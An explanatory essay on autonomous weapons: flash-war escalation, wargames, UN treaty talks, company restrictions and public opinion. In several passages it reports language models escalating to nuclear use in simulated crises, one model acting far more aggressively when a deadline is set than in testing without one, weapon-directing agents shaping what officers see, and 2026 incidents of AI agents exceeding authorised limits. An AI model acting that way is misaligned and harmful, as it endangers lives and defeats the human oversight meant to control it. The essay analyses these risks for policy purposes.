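A supervisor can stop only their own side's weapons. If the enemy has also set its weapons to fire automatically, the two sides' machines will react to each other, and a small mistake could start a battle that neither government wanted. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the new risks that analysts expect from military AI.

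### How an accident could become a battle

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait in peacetime with uncrewed boats set to return fire without approval. One night a boat mistakes a flare from a fishing vessel for a missile launch and fires at the nearest rival boat. That boat and another one nearby detect the shot and fire back. The first navy's boats detect those shots and return fire. Every boat after the first correctly detected that someone was shooting, so better sensors would not have ended the exchange once it had begun.

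How far the fighting spreads depends on m, the average number of return shots each shot provokes. If m is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − m) shots, which is two shots if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the exchange can grow until the boats run out of targets or ammunition. With m at 1.5 and 20 seconds between rounds, the boats would fire an average of about 170 shots in the first 200 seconds, while the duty officer might still be trying to reach the defence minister.

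A larger area makes the first mistake more likely because more boats meet. If rival boats come close to each other 200 times a day, and one encounter in 10,000 leads to a mistaken attack, such an attack will happen every 50 days on average. A commander already at war might accept that rate, but in peacetime any of those attacks could start a war.

### The comparison with a stock-market crash

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. As trading programs reacted to one another's sales, the Dow Jones index fell until it was down about 9 per cent. An automatic safeguard at a Chicago exchange then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

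The crash shows that fast programs can together produce a result nobody chose, even if each follows a sensible rule. An exchange can see every order, stop all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards, whereas nobody has such control over two hostile navies or can undo the sinking of a ship. But weapons are much slower than trades. A missile may take minutes to reach its target, and a boat carries a limited number of them, so officers could have more time to intervene than traders did.

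Each navy could install its own safeguard, such as a rule that its boats stop firing after five shots unless an officer renews permission. But the side that stops first may lose boats to the side that keeps firing. An agreement made in peacetime could help, and CNAS (2024) proposed confidence-building measures for American and Chinese uncrewed systems. Existing agreements are poorly suited to such craft. Tom Shugart of CNAS told Breaking Defense that some require precautions an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting a lookout, while others cover only crewed craft.

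### Could machines calm a crisis?

Machines might also prevent some accidental battles. Arkin's argument about the checkpoint applies at sea too, because an uncrewed boat can wait to see whether the other side is really attacking.

Leaders may also feel less pressure to retaliate when they have lost only a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due to begin, and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if Iran had killed a pilot. But Iran might also have been less willing to shoot at a crewed aircraft. Uncrewed craft could therefore make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common, and a single case can't show which effect is larger.

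Both arguments are good reasons to order uncrewed boats not to return fire in peacetime. If a navy can accept losing a boat, the boat does not need to defend itself, and the exchange in the strait would end after the first shot. It would be much harder to give the same order to a warship with 300 people on board.

The Belfer Center at Harvard expects that if China blockaded Taiwan, American leaders would probably limit the use of autonomous weapons, partly because of the risk of escalation. That restraint might not last once the two sides started shooting at each other.

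### A wargame with autonomous forces

In 2020, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate actions provoke the other more than intended.

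To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had. A government that switches its fleet to automatic signals to its rival that any attack will bring a response. If governments did this in a real crisis, the number of weapons on automatic would peak when a mistake was most dangerous. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that the other side wants to de-escalate.

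The wargame is useful evidence about how people might use such weapons, but RAND calls the study exploratory. The game's designers also had to decide how its machines would behave, and different assumptions might have led to less escalation.

### Wargames played by language models

More recent experiments let AI models make the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations, all controlled by copies of the same language model. The five models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten simulations in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict.

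Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and on each turn every nation chose from 27 actions, including trade deals, military spending and nuclear attack. The researchers gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. In the scenario without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

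GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions and ended one of its explanations with "We have it! Let's use it." The models with safety training rarely chose them. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Rivera and colleagues also called their work a proof of concept and acknowledged that the nations' conflicting goals and the wording of the instructions could affect the results. Still, the large differences between models are a reason not to assume that software will stay calm simply because it has no emotions.

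### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

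In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
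| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The results for all-out war are the most relevant to accidents. Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised attack. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. These accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme action short of all-out war, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

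The models also tended not to back down. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or an attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. When the game had a fixed end, it used them every time and won six of eight matches. An army that tested it only without a deadline would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

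However, the game's rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. Payne also told the models that one leader had a high tolerance for risk. No people played the same games, so we can't tell whether they would have done better, but Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

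Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and says nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. Neither his experiment nor the one by Rivera and colleagues included real sensors, limited ammunition or weapons that react within seconds. The experiments show that language models can escalate in a crisis game and that their behaviour can change sharply with the circumstances, but not how likely a real accidental war is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method currently exists to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

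### When a general-purpose model directs the weapons

A general-purpose model that directs weapons along a whole front interprets the overall situation as well as individual objects, so it could wrongly conclude that a ceasefire has ended. That one mistake could send hundreds of weapons into action, even if every weapon correctly identified its own target. A munition with a fixed target profile can attack the wrong lorry, but it can't make this kind of mistake.

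Davidovic explains why such a mistake would be hard to catch. An agent built on a language model can decide when to ask a person for help. Developers can write a rule about when it must ask, but if the model has to interpret that rule, it still partly decides when to ask. The agent also remembers earlier events. If a certain radar pattern once came just before an ambush, the agent may raise its estimate of the threat when it sees a similar pattern, although an officer sees nothing unusual. The officer can't easily tell whether the agent has noticed something important or mistaken a harmless exercise for an attack.

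Final approval by an officer may not solve this, since the agent selects what the officer sees. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. In a crisis, an officer may similarly approve a sensible response to an attack that never happened.

Armies have shown interest in this kind of control. Davidovic cites a $100 million prize announced by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that would let commanders direct many autonomous vehicles in plain language. Such software could save a lot of work, and much of it might only plan routes or move sensors. It becomes dangerous when it also decides what counts as a threat and can order weapons to respond.

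Testing one side's agent would not be enough, because escalation depends on both sides. In Payne's experiment, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. An army can run thousands of simulated crises against its own software, but it is unlikely to have a copy of the enemy's.

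In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what people had authorised, so commanders can't assume that an agent will respect a limit just because its instructions include one. Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic and suggests safeguards that include rules the language model does not interpret. For example, a separate, much simpler program could enforce the boundary and the expiry time, though the agent could still plan badly within those limits.

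### Nuclear weapons

Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons is a separate question, and far fewer people defend it. The World Economic Forum (2018) recalls 26 September 1983, when a Soviet computer warned an officer of an American missile launch. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. If the computer had been able to order a retaliatory strike, nobody would have had the chance to question the warning. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

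Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could still cause a nuclear crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, a country's means of retaliating after a nuclear attack. Uncrewed craft hunting submarines across an ocean might find some that carry nuclear missiles. A munition sent against air defence radars over a wide region might hit one that also warns of nuclear attack. The enemy could take either as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the commander had never considered one. Planners therefore need to keep such targets out of the weapon's reach, which is harder in a large area because they may not know where all of them are.

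### Wars that cost the attacker fewer lives

Some risks would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly and never started a war by accident. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that even if autonomous weapons did not increase civilian casualties, they would make wars more frequent, because leaders who send machines face less anger at home than leaders who send soldiers. If each war caused 40 per cent fewer deaths, about 67 per cent more wars would cancel the gain.

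They also expect weaker opponents to adapt. People who can't put pressure on an invader by killing its soldiers on the battlefield may turn to terrorism or attack civilians in the invader's country. War crimes may also be easier to hide with fewer soldiers present.

This argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how many more wars there would be. Cheap autonomous weapons could also help a small country deter an invasion. Remotely controlled drones already keep soldiers out of danger, but an army needs people to operate them. Autonomy matters more if it lets a government fight over a large area with very few people.

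Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield. They also suggest public reports on how armies use the weapons, and independent observers in command centres. The reports and observers seem easier to defend than the human presence, because few governments would tell soldiers' families that their relatives were being put in danger partly to make war less attractive.

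### Armed groups

The weapons are likely to spread. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries, and consider worldwide availability inevitable. Much of the technology has civilian uses, so they think restrictions on AI hardware and software would be futile.

Armed groups already know how to use drones. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from small commercial drones flown by remote control. Autonomy would let a group launch more drones than it had pilots and attack places where jammers block the radio link. The attackers could also be far away by the time the drones struck.

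A group that wants to kill civilians could use much simpler software than a lawful army, because it does not need an accurate target profile. High error rates that should stop an army from using a weapon in a city would not deter such a group. Controlling a large area is harder, because it requires many aircraft, explosives and a way to replace losses. Governments may be unable to keep recognition software from these groups, but they can still guard their own munitions and make explosives difficult to buy. Rules that limit what armies produce would also leave fewer finished weapons for groups to steal or capture.

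### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Governments could also turn these weapons on their own people. A ruler who wants to crush a protest normally needs soldiers or police who are willing to shoot, and sometimes they refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other units obeyed and killed at least several hundred people. Such refusals are an unreliable protection, but they have sometimes saved lives.

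Autonomous weapons could let a ruler use force against a crowd while relying on the loyalty of far fewer people. Technicians would still have to arm and repair the machines, and some might refuse or sabotage them, but most would never have to face the crowd. Covering a large area makes the danger worse, since a ruler could threaten a whole city at once without stationing troops in every district. This concentration of power could also threaten the ruler, because anyone who took over the control software would command the entire force.

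The talks in Geneva only partly address this danger. The CCW applies to wars, including civil wars for states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but not to riots and similar unrest. A new protocol with the same scope would not stop a government from using autonomous weapons against protesters. Human rights law already forbids killing protesters this way, but it does not stop governments from buying the weapons. A treaty that banned the production and possession of weapons that select people as targets would make them harder to obtain for use at home as well as in war.

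## What do governments and AI companies accept?

Governments at the Geneva talks broadly accept that people must remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and many want limits on where it may search and for how long. They disagree about whether those limits should be required or only recommended, and whether a treaty should make them binding. By the end of November 2026, they had agreed on non-binding elements and two more years of talks.

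### The limits in the drafts

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) called on states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. One way to do this was to limit the weapon's types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and how many engagements it may carry out by itself. A separate measure would have kept the weapon inside a "defined perimeter" and allowed it to attack only "military objects".

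The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. When the weapon covers a large area, this prohibition matters more than the list of limits, because it applies directly to a commander who does not know what the weapon will encounter.

None of these provisions contained a number. In the last week of talks, the ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A state could therefore draw the perimeter around a whole province and set the duration at a month, as long as it showed that it could anticipate and limit the effects. A commander who knows that the illustrative weapon will make about ten wrong attacks over 10,000 square kilometres has anticipated its effects but not limited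 them.

The July 2026 draft was weaker. It dropped the restriction to military objects and, apparently, the defined perimeter that was part of the same measure. The other limits remained on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements.

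During that week the chair suggested new wording that left out the number of engagements. One argument for leaving it out was that the phrase "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway agreed, but wanted the number restored because it thought the text should give guidance that is as concrete as possible. It argued that a weapon's results are more likely to match what the commander intended if the weapon needs new permission after a certain number of attacks. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the number restored.

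Software that assigns targets to many launchers can trigger hundreds of attacks within a small area and a short time, so limits on area and duration would do little to contain the harm from a fault in the software.

### What survived in September

The group adopted its final report on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented it a week later and said it included a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to put that into practice, but he did not list the measures. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions from the final text does not include the limits on targets, time and area, so those three probably survived in some form. Neither account shows whether the limit on the number of engagements was restored.

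The deletions that Human Rights Watch did report are:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- references to international law beyond IHL
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The last deletion matters most for a large area. A commander cannot estimate how many wrong attacks to expect without knowing how reliably the weapon tells targets from lookalikes. The ICRC had called the predictability and reliability requirements essential to making human control meaningful. According to the chair, the final text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement would be hard for an army to meet without testing the weapon, but it sets no minimum level of reliability.

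The second deletion may have removed less than it appears to. The chair described the adopted standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed similar wording during the week, and Norway understood it to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. But the standard would not cover a police force that uses the same weapon against a crowd in peacetime.

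Human Rights Watch blames the changes on certain states, including Russia and the United States. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports similar criticism from campaign groups. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The document list from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted the report.

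### Are the limits duties or options?

Delegates spent much of the final week on how strongly to word the introduction to the list of measures. Israel wanted it to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" the ones listed. Israel considered them practical tools that might help a state follow the law in some circumstances, and said that the United States and South Korea shared this reading. Canada also said that the measures were not existing obligations and that states did not have to apply all of them together.

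Pakistan objected that states could then pick from the list as it suited them. Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. The ICRC argued that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures, though the details will vary, because they are already worded so generally that they are a bare minimum.

If the limits are options, an army using a munition that searches farmland for a week could decide that a boundary is enough and set no time limit. If they are duties, the army has to set a time limit, but it can still choose a week. The stronger version requires planners to consider every limit but doesn't specify how strict any of them should be.

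Israel also wanted to change a rule requiring a person to make or authorise any change to the weapon's mission parameters. It proposed to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a lawful update might happen within limits that people had set beforehand, without anyone involved at the time. That is reasonable for a correction to the navigation software. But if a weapon could widen its own search area or target profile whenever it calculated that this was lawful, the commander could no longer rely on the limits approved before launch.

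### The order of three words

For years the drafts referred to "human judgment and control". In the final week the chair changed the order to "control and human judgment", which is how the phrase appears in his account of the adopted text. Delegates argued over the order because it affects whether a decision made before launch can be enough.

Israel supported the new order. It said the old phrase could suggest that someone must continuously supervise the weapon, whereas people might exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order, arguing that human control is only one of the controls that may be needed to comply with IHL.

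Pakistan feared that the new phrase would let a state claim that a machine was controlling itself. Its delegate argued that people set the boundary, the duration and the target profile. The British and Pakistani positions are compatible in practice, because a program can enforce a boundary that a person must first set.

The more important disagreement was over human control after launch. The chair had proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Norway objected that this seemed to make a decision before activation sufficient in every case, even though attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess when circumstances change. It wanted people to remain able to act on a new judgement while the weapon was operating.

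Singapore had already objected that a similar proposal from Ireland would be impossible to carry out in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving nobody time to intervene. Norway answered that its wording meant only that when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. It did not demand constant control.

Pakistan drew a useful distinction between care and capacity. Suppose an officer studies a valley thoroughly, finds no civilians and launches a munition that can search for nine hours but cannot receive messages. Two hours later, a refugee column enters the valley. The officer took care but has no capacity to stop the attack. This complies with a rule that requires only care, but if the rule also requires capacity, the officer should have chosen a shorter mission or a weapon that could receive messages.

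Singapore's objection is sound for missiles, but it doesn't justify exempting weapons that search for hours from the requirement. Even the ICRC accepts that the law does not always require people to control the weapon directly, but it holds that they must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. That standard can allow an automatic defence around a ship, but it rules out most long searches over inhabited land.

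The drafts were similarly flexible about human override. Under the December 2025 version, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition that nobody can recall would therefore comply with this provision if it had a reliable self-destruct timer.

### Where the main states stand

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In 2025, they also objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States considered the term new and not required by international humanitarian law, while Russia called it subjective and open to different interpretations.

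The United States applies its own restrictions through the Pentagon's directive. In Geneva, according to Pakistan's delegate, it proposed that people should put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Russia would let each state choose its forms and methods of control. It wants the talks to continue, but only within the CCW, where decisions need its consent.

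China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules within the CCW, and told the preparatory meeting in September that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. But in a 2022 working paper, it described the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. These weapons are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to do things that people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. For example, it would not cover a swarm that searched a province for soldiers if somebody could switch the swarm off.

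Israel, which developed the Harpy, maintains that existing IHL is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. Turkey, whose industry produces the Kargu-2, joined the consensus in September on conditions it read into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the group's work should neither lead to nor form the basis of a binding instrument. It added that "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has. Turkey also understands the rule on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised.

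India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 and has called a binding treaty premature. The United Kingdom supported the general approach of the chair's text and wanted a new mandate to build on it, but did not call for a treaty in its September statements.

Ukraine's position has to be inferred. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on behalf of 44 CCW parties, not including Ukraine. Brazil explained in a separate paper, CCW (2025), that the joint statement supported the draft and moving towards negotiations. Ukraine's absence does not prove that it opposes a treaty, but it loses drones to jamming every day, so it has an obvious reason to avoid promising to keep them under control.

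The paper's supporters include France, Germany and Italy, which have large arms industries. Austria goes further than most, insisting that people must always remain in control. In September it warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve the outstanding issues.

The table compares these positions on the three conditions. A dash means that the statements described above leave the point open.

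| State or body | Limits on the weapon's role or scale | Deciding before launch | Ability to stop the weapon | New binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Options, not duties | Can be part of control | – | Opposed |
| Russia | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides | Opposed |
| China | Would ban a narrow class | – | Weapons nobody can stop are unacceptable | Open to rules agreed by consensus |
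| Israel | Options, not duties | Can be enough | No continuous supervision required | Sees no need |
| Turkey | Only what existing law requires | Can authorise later autonomous functions | No constant control required | Opposed |
| United Kingdom | Supports them in principle | Part of control over the weapon's whole life | – | Left open |
| Austria and Brazil | Support those in the draft | One part of human control | Required, or the weapon must disable itself | In favour |
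| ICRC | Wants them stricter than in the draft | Not enough by itself | Required, or the weapon must disable itself | In favour |

Most states that resist duties accept some version of all three conditions but want to decide for themselves when each applies. This makes it fairly easy to agree on general principles. However, a principle that each army interprets for itself gives little assurance to its enemies or to civilians.

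### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Support for a treaty had grown in the months before it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. By the end of the September session, the count was 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55 per cent).

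Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly appealed for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

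The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that 127 others support. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week, according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that both Russia and the United States opposed binding rules and that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate".

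Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference reached a compromise to "develop" or "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. According to Anews, the Group of Governmental Experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

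The new mandate is a step forward because it lets the group draft an instrument, while the previous one let it formulate only elements of one. But the states that kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate in 2026 can also refuse a binding protocol in 2028. Even if they agree to one, it will bind only the states that join it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, though she acknowledged that people might focus on what the outcome lacked. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

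Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia or the United States would not restrict the weapons those two countries use, but it would still bind the states that joined and could make it harder for manufacturers to find buyers or partners abroad. A treaty negotiated inside the CCW is more likely to include the main military powers, but they can demand weaker rules in return for joining.

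### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and support for action has been much broader there. The Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted on 1 December 2025, called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots reported that 156 states had backed the resolution.

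The resolution affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons alongside IHL and the UN Charter. It expresses concern about an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. It also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, which gives defenders of machine control some support. It proposes no limit on area, time or number of attacks.

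In October 2026, 163 states supported a new resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly adopted each of its three earlier resolutions on the subject in December, after the committee stage.

These votes are not binding, and they overstate how many governments are ready to accept strict rules. A state can vote for negotiations towards an unspecified instrument without saying what it would give up. By September, only 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, fewer than half the number that supported the resolution a month later. Still, the votes make it harder for opponents to claim that only a few campaigners want new rules.

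### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Private companies can impose conditions too, because armed forces depend on them for the most capable AI models. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a public dispute with the Pentagon over such conditions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) connects the dispute to a wider tension between civilian rules for AI and governments' wish to decide security policy for themselves.

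Anthropic supplied models to the Pentagon but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said that it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier should not dictate how the military made its decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His position is closer to Arkin's than to the moral ban sought by Stop Killer Robots. Anthropic's restriction also did not cover software that recommends targets, and the US military reportedly used an Anthropic chatbot for this purpose in the war with Iran.

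When Anthropic did not give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so a ruling would not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

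OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction resembles Anthropic's but depends on rules that the government can change. The Pentagon's directive already does not require a person to approve each attack. If the revised version required even less human control, OpenAI's restriction would cover fewer uses.

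OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, so that the Pentagon could not install them inside a weapon. This is an obstacle for a munition that has to recognise targets after it loses its data link, but less of one for software that assigns targets across a whole front. Such software could run in a distant data centre and send orders to the launchers.

A company's restrictions can stop a particular model from controlling weapons, at least while the company and its customer keep to the contract, but an army can still switch to a competitor or build its own system. The recognition software in a loitering munition also does not need a frontier language model. Company policies therefore matter most for the general-purpose agents that Davidovic describes, since only a few companies can currently supply the most capable ones.

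### What the public accepts

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026. The researchers had registered their study plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data.

Each participant rated six military uses of AI, three that involved lethal force and three that did not. In each set of three, the AI supported a person's decisions in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another and acted with full autonomy in the third. The researchers could therefore compare people's reactions to lethality with their reactions to automation.

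Public support for military AI was consistently lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as the machine became more autonomous. In all nine countries, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support. But people did not reject military AI as a whole, and Jungherr and colleagues describe public opinion as conditionally permissive.

They also tested three explanations for people's views. The best predictor of support across the six uses was whether a person thought AI was beneficial in general. People with more hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions reduced support mainly for fully autonomous lethal force and had little effect on support for the other uses.

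The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Some of them may have thought that their own country needed the technology because it was dangerous, which resembles the argument from deterrence. The survey can't confirm this, because it shows only that the two attitudes are correlated.

In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI. In the United Kingdom and the United States, people who trusted the United States were also more likely to support it.

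These results give some support to governments that want a person involved in lethal decisions. They do not show how much involvement people would consider enough, or whether people would accept a machine that hunted missile boats in a closed stretch of sea but reject one that searched a town for soldiers. The six uses differed in lethality and automation, not in the size of the area or the type of target. People also answered before the American campaign against Iran and the missile strike on the school in Minab, which may have changed some minds.
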